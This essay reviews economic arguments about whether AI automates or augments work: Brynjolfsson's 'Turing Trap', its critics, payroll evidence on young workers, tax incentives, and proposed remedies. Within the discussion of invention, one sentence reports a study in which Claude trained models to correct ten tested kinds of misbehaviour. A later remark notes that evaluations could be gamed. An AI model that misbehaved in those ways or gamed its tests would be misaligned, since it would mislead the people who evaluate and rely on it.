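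As long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head, the business produces the most if she also owns the ovens. She could then run the café alone if talks with headquarters broke down, which gives her a reason to keep learning about her customers. If AI can copy what she knows, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge. Let λ be the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the return on her effort, and let α be the fraction of the uncoordinated return that she could get on her own. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is then proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns everything and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is sure to produce more if

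λ > 1 + 3α

If she could get 20 percent of the return alone, for example, coordination has to raise it by more than 60 percent. The model also limits how many cafés headquarters can track, and central ownership becomes more attractive as AI raises that limit.

Central ownership can therefore be efficient and still take away the manager's fallback, so competition between companies would not prevent it. An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough, bake and hand out samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the growing market share of the largest American retailers. Both examples predate generative AI, so they show that computers can centralize decisions, but not how far AI will centralize them.

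Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. In a franchise, the local procedures are often already in a manual, while the hard-to-copy knowledge of marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. With good AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, though they expect centralization to prevail where coordination matters a lot. Goldfarb also thinks AI is likely to spread as widely as personal computers and the internet did, though he says this will depend partly on competition and regulation.

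### When automating one job opens it to others

Goldfarb had earlier challenged the essay itself. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that a machine that copies a rare skill hurts the people who have it but can help everyone who lacks it. London taxi drivers typically spent three to four years memorizing the city's streets. Phones now provide directions for free, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. But digital maps, together with apps that match drivers to passengers, let almost anyone with a car do similar work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues write that more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber. (Many of them drive only part-time.)

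In their model, a job combines a skilled task with an ordinary one, and companies at first hire only people who can do both. Then AI takes over the skilled task. As an illustration, suppose skilled workers earn $100 a day and other people earn $60 working for themselves. With the AI, which costs $56 a day per worker, anyone can produce $140 of output a day. Employers compete for workers until everyone earns the remaining $84. If one worker in three is skilled, the total pay of three workers rises from $220 to $252, although the skilled worker loses $16.

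This good result depends on the price of the AI. If a single company controls it and charges $80, everyone earns $60. The ordinary workers are no better off than before, and the skilled worker has lost $40. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI's owners might have enough market power to capture the gains this way.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that automation does not always hurt workers and augmentation does not always help them. They add that computers and the internet, which mostly did things people could not do, increased inequality by helping those who were already well paid. But Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining still applies to workers whose skill the machine copies. Agrawal and colleagues find that the possibility of using AI can lower skilled workers' pay even if no company adopts it, as with the technician. In their account, automation helps workers only if some task is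 left for people to do, so it would not help them in a world where androids could do everything.

### Which abilities the AI improves in

In *The Turing Valley* (2024, revised January 2026), Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School, study AI's effect on workers' total income. They assume that every problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and that AI is better than people at one and worse at the other. They also assume that all people are identical, that there is more machine time than people can use, and that asking for help takes time. Markets are competitive, so everyone earns what they add to output.

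In this model, improving AI where it is already stronger than people never lowers labor income. The effect of improving it where people are stronger depends on whether a person and an AI can combine partial solutions.

Suppose they can. The AI does the work and passes the problems it can't solve to a person. The person has enough of the first kind of knowledge for 50 percent of problems and enough of the second for 60 percent. The AI has enough for 80 percent and 20 percent. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the AI solves 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of problems alone, and the two together solve 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent. The AI therefore passes on 84 percent of problems, and the person's help solves 32 of every 84. Pay is proportional to that success rate, and the table shows how it changes as the AI improves.

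| AI's knowledge (first kind, second kind) | AI alone solves | Together they solve | Requests where the person can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 16% | 48% | 38% |
| 90%, 20% | 18% | 54% | 44% |
| 80%, 40% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The person becomes more useful when the AI gets better at what it already does well. If the AI instead gets better at what the person does well, the two can't solve anything together that they couldn't before, and the person's pay falls by more than a third.

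The result can reverse if a person and an AI can't combine partial solutions, so one of them has to solve the whole problem. Suppose people do the work and consult the AI when they are stuck. An AI with fewer weak spots solves more of the problems they bring. Its rent goes up, but one machine serves several workers, so each pays only part of the increase. If people have little enough of the first kind of knowledge, labor income is highest when the AI is perfect at everything. As with comparative advantage, this holds only while machine time is valuable, so it wouldn't protect workers from androids that cost almost nothing to run.

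Brynjolfsson's advice to build AI for things that people do badly holds in both cases. His warning about copying human strengths is certain to hold only where people and AI can combine partial solutions, and Ide and Talamàs note that studies of human-AI teams have not measured how common this is. The model leaves out bargaining and differences between workers, but it implies that every improvement in AI raises machine owners' income, so Brynjolfsson's concern about concentrated wealth remains even where workers gain.

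### Young workers in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson has since looked for signs of replacement in records from the payroll processor ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, revised August 2026) tracked the employment of millions of American workers through June 2026. The researchers found no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI, employment was 19 percent below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

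Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in their summary of the revision, in *No Widespread Displacement*, that employment of the exposed young workers fell by about 11 percent from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, while employment of the less exposed group grew by about 10 percent. The 19 percent is the gap between the two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), and about half of it comes from the less exposed group's growth. The same measure stood at 15 percent with data to July 2025. The 13 percent that many people quoted in 2025 is a different measure, which allowed for changes in each company's overall hiring, so the gap did not grow from 13 to 19 percent.

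The details fit the essay's account of replacement fairly well. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of letting more of them go. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. It has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice.

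These findings fit less well with the hope that AI will open skilled work to newcomers, because employers are not hiring newcomers. They also seem to conflict with the customer support study, in which newcomers gained the most. Both results could be true if AI makes newcomers so much more productive that a company needs fewer of them.

Skeptics attribute the gap to higher interest rates, remote work, and cutbacks at technology companies after the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for exposure to interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. Education is a stronger objection, because the gap shrinks when they account for it. Part of what looks like an effect of AI may therefore be a weak job market for young people with certain levels of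 schooling.

They also acknowledge that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each company's overall hiring point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to modeling choices. The researchers describe the results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

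However, workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs, and payroll records provide little evidence either way. So far, the records show a change in employment but hardly any in base pay, whereas the technician kept her job but her pay fell. The small change in base pay is weak evidence against a broad loss of bargaining power, because employers seldom cut current employees' salaries, base pay excludes bonuses and stock, and people who were never hired have no pay to record. A better test would be whether workers in exposed occupations now get a smaller share of any rise in their employers' profits.

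## Why developers, businesses and governments favor automation, and the proposed remedies

Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, businesses and governments all have reasons to push automation further than is good for society, and to neglect augmentation. He does not object to automation itself, and expects machines that match human abilities to create a lot of wealth and leisure.

Economists would normally expect the market to get the balance about right. By the first welfare theorem, market prices lead, under certain conditions, to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Brynjolfsson argues that AI breaks those conditions in two ways. The theorem assumes a fixed set of technologies, whereas AI is a new technology that leads people to invent others. Automation also harms people who take no part in the transaction. Suppose a machine saves a company $5,000 a year by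 replacing a worker, and her unemployment costs her family and neighbors $8,000 a year. The company buys the machine because it doesn't bear those costs, even though society as a whole loses $3,000 a year. Brynjolfsson's examples of such harms are alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse in places with fading opportunities.

Brynjolfsson's argument about outside costs is sound, at least where displaced workers struggle to find new jobs, but his argument about innovation is weaker. Inventors usually capture only part of the value of what they invent, so there is reason to expect too little innovation of every kind, including automation. To show a bias toward automation, he would need evidence that augmentation benefits outsiders more than automation does, and he gives little.

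### Why researchers and managers choose automation

Professors have to find new, useful and achievable projects for their graduate students. Copying a human ability is a safe choice because people already do the task, which proves it is possible. Brynjolfsson thinks this habit leads researchers to problems that are harder and less valuable than the alternatives. Machines struggle to pick the ripest blueberry from a bush, but they can see X-rays and scan billions of web pages, which no person can do.

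His claim that human abilities are the harder target has held up better for physical work than for writing and programming. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text that people wrote, so skills that leave a written record turned out to be fairly easy to copy. This gives researchers another reason to imitate people.

Managers also find automating a task easier than redesigning work. A company can use a machine for an existing task, leave the rest unchanged, and test whether the task now costs less. To redesign the work, it has to understand how its many tasks depend on one another. Labor is the largest cost at almost every company, and managers can cut costs on their own, whereas a new product needs customers. Many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

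Daron Acemoglu adds reasons specific to the AI industry. In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which Huxiu (2026) republished in Chinese, he attributes the preference for automation to the large technology companies' reliance on selling software and advertising, and to their power to keep out newcomers. He also thinks the industry's leaders are fixated on superhuman machines and underestimate what people can do.

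There is some recent evidence that managers who only replace workers with machines miss the larger gains. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. The interviewees were all Anthropic's customers, and Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. Reorganizing also does not always augment workers, because a company can redesign its work to need fewer of them.

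### Taxes on wages and on machines

Brynjolfsson begins his argument that governments favor automation by comparing two companies that each use AI to make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income taxes on wages, so he concludes that the second pays far less in total.

He doesn't specify the wages, so suppose each employee earns $100,000, is single and takes the standard deduction. At 2026 federal rates, the tax bill in millions of dollars is as follows.

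| | 1,000 employees | No employees |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax (21% of profit) | 210.0 | 210.0 |
| Payroll taxes (15.3% of wages, employer and employee together) | 15.3 | 0 |
| Employees' income tax | 13.2 | 0 |
| Total | 238.5 | 210.0 |

The company without employees generates 12 percent less tax. If the thousand people all find other jobs at $80,000, they pay about $21 million in tax, and the gap shrinks to about $7.5 million.

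The example is also a poor test of whether the tax code favors machines. Both companies make the same profit, but the first generates more income because it also pays its workers $100 million. Taxes take 21.5 percent of all the income it generates, including the employer's payroll tax, and 21 percent of the other company's. The incentive to automate depends on how the tax on one more worker compares with the tax on one more machine. Hiring one of these workers costs the company $107,650, of which she takes home about $79,200, so taxes take 26 percent.

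The matching rate for a machine is harder to find. Brynjolfsson compares the top income tax rate on wages, 37 percent, with the 20 percent rate on long-term capital gains. Both rates still apply, but the comparison leaves out the corporate tax. A dollar of profit loses 21 cents to corporate tax and then 20 percent of the rest to the shareholder's tax, for a total of 36.8 cents, almost the same as a dollar of wages taxed at the top rate. Capital's advantage comes from the other rules he mentions, which let shareholders put off the tax until they sell and let their heirs escape it on gains made before they inherited.

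Companies can also deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo took such rules into account in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), which Brynjolfsson cites. They estimated that labor was taxed at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and equipment and software at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, replacing the system of the 2010s with the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by about 4 percent.

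The tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 probably widened this gap. It permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. The share they could deduct that year had dropped to 40 percent by the start of 2025. The law also restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, including software development. A company that buys a $1 million robot can now cut that year's tax bill by $210,000, instead of waiting years for part of the saving. Companies could always deduct wages immediately, so the corporate tax now treats the robot and the worker alike, but payroll and income taxes still fall on the worker's pay. Temporary deductions for tips and overtime reduce the tax on some wages until 2028.

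### Does augmentation create more value?

Brynjolfsson also argues that automation is the less productive choice. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all his fellow Greeks' work, such as herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had leisure, but not antibiotics or airplanes. Most of the value the economy has added since then comes from new goods and services, which created new work. He cites a finding by the economist David Autor and colleagues that 60 percent of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

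Brynjolfsson's modern example is Amazon. Jeff Bezos could have replaced bookstore cashiers with robots and saved a little money. Instead, Amazon combined people and machines in a new kind of store that was open at all hours and offered reader reviews and a far larger selection.

Both examples support the claim that new products are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones, but new products don't necessarily help workers. Amazon mostly extended the abilities of its customers, and it replaced clerks in bookstores that closed. The 60 percent figure measures how much new work has appeared, whatever caused it. However, Autor and his colleagues did find that new kinds of work emerged where inventions complemented an occupation, not where they automated its tasks.

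The Greek example assumes that nobody automates invention. Daedalus was an inventor, and if his machines could also have done his job, the economy would have moved beyond clay pots. This matters now that AI is making discoveries. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude train other models on its own to improve their scores on tests of ten kinds of misbehavior. It found fixes for all ten that did not reduce the models' abilities. A more famous example is Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude. Human-like AI can therefore produce new things as well as cheaper old ones, a possibility that Brynjolfsson's contrast between the two mostly leaves out.

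Experiments with human-AI teams raise another doubt. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better partner working alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, people identified birds in photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the team with 90 percent. In general, teams gained when people were the stronger partner and lost when the AI was. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

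As AI improves, more tasks should resemble the hotel reviews. But the experiments mostly tested tasks that people and AI could each do alone, while Brynjolfsson argues that the largest benefits come from work that neither could do before. The experiments are good evidence against keeping a person in every decision, but they provide little evidence about the value of new products.

### Delegation and collaboration in practice

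If the incentives favor automation as strongly as Brynjolfsson believes, people's use of AI should show it. In a series of reports called the Economic Index, Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with Claude as automated or augmented. A conversation counts as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input or only sends back corrections, and as augmented if the user works on the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check work.

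On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, neither augmentation nor automation has become much more common than the other. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) classified 56 percent of conversations as augmented and 41 percent as automated in January 2025. Automation was more common by August, but in November augmentation was again more common, by 52 to 45 percent. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic found another small rise in augmentation in February 2026. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely to work with it step by step, which does not fit the idea that users delegate more as they gain experience.

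Companies that build Claude into their own software automate much more than people who use it through chat. In September 2025, Anthropic reported automation in 77 percent of these business uses. The share fell sharply by February 2026, but these uses were still far more likely than chats to run without a person involved.

The latest report in the series, from June 2026, gives no overall share. It compares chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, with Claude Code, which can work for hours by itself (Anthropic, 2026). People gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code, mostly because they delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but one instruction in Claude Code. So a shift toward such tools can increase automation even if chat use hardly changes.

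Counting conversations can also miss how much work each one replaces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees in August 2026. Output per employee rose, and reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even nontechnical staff half the work week. Human attention had become the scarce resource, which should make the people who supervise agents more valuable. But the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, in line with the payroll evidence on young workers.

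None of these figures measures automation in Brynjolfsson's sense. When someone asks Claude to translate a letter she couldn't otherwise read, the Index counts the request as automated, even though she is doing something new. A student learning algebra from Claude counts as augmented, even if Claude has replaced a paid tutor. The Index tracks how people divide a task with the machine, so it doesn't show whether they are using AI to replace workers.

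### Brynjolfsson's remedies

Brynjolfsson would change the incentives, not the pace of the technology. He would tax income from labor and capital more equally, and sees a case for taxing labor less than capital, because widely shared prosperity benefits everyone. One way is to expand the earned income tax credit, which adds to the incomes of low-paid workers. The tax bias is the best measured of the incentives he describes, so correcting it is his best-supported proposal. But it would be expensive, since taxes on wages provide much of the government's revenue, and a modest change in relative costs would not save a job that a machine does for a tenth of the price.

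He also wants governments to provide or subsidize training. For every dollar a company spends on machine learning, it may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible investments in its people. A company that pays for training may lose the worker to a competitor, and workers often can't afford the training themselves, so the market supplies too little of it. This is a standard argument for subsidies, and it holds whether or not AI replaces many workers. Subsidies help less, though, if machines can soon do the work that people were trained for.

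His remedy for researchers is to change how they test AI. Most tests measure what a system can do alone. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", named after the human-machine chess teams, in which people and AI solve tasks together. *UpBench* (2025), a paper about testing AI on freelance jobs, describes the aim as measuring how well a system augments and collaborates with people. Suppose one model scores 80 alone and 82 with a person, while another scores 75 alone and 88 with a person. The first model would rank higher on an ordinary test, and the second would rank higher on a centaur evaluation.

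Such tests are slower and more expensive because they need people, and the scores depend on which people take part. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges practical difficulties but considers them solvable. A high team score can also come almost entirely from the machine. Researchers would also have to report how the AI scores on its own, or developers could get high scores by building a system that makes its human partner irrelevant.

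### Can governments steer AI toward helping workers?

Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to go further. In *Building Pro-Worker AI* (Brookings, 2026), they argue that companies see more profit in automating expertise than in making it more valuable, and propose nine ways public policy could change this. One is to focus on health care and education. An AI tool that identifies which students are struggling, and with what, could make a teacher more effective and might lead schools to hire more teachers.

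In his July essay, Acemoglu also calls for equal taxes on labor and capital, public money for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising and a market in which experts can sell high-quality data. But he thinks a change of perspective matters more than any of these, and writes that the most important tool is "not a silver bullet policy" (quoted in IANS, *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality*, 2026).

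The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker AI in advance. Acemoglu and his colleagues describe five types of technology and say that only the type that creates new tasks is sure to help workers. They consider a technology's effects mixed when it lets less expert people do expert work, because the experts may lose their premium. Gans replies that education does this too, and that nobody calls universal schooling anti-worker. The teaching tool could help or hurt teachers, depending on whether it makes good teachers more valuable or lets almost anyone teach.

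Gans also thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels. He finds no clear connection between such a failure and most of the nine proposals. Brynjolfsson's essay partly meets this demand by identifying a tax bias, the external costs of job loss and underinvestment in training. These failures justify correcting prices, which officials can do without knowing which inventions will help workers. Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives to mandates or bans on particular technologies because, he admits, it is hard in practice to tell technologies that complement workers from those that replace them. The case for governments choosing technologies is stronger in schools and health care, where they already pay for much of what people use.

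Acemoglu and Gans continued the argument in October 2026, but focused more on safety and control than on jobs. According to Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu would confine AI to safe uses until people understand it better. Acemoglu also argued that if AI will shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction. Gans agreed that people in AI laboratories are already imposing their choices on everyone else, but he objected that limits set in advance would stop most experiments and leave the rest to a few insiders. The same problem arises with jobs, because it is hard to know what new work a tool will create until many people have tried it.
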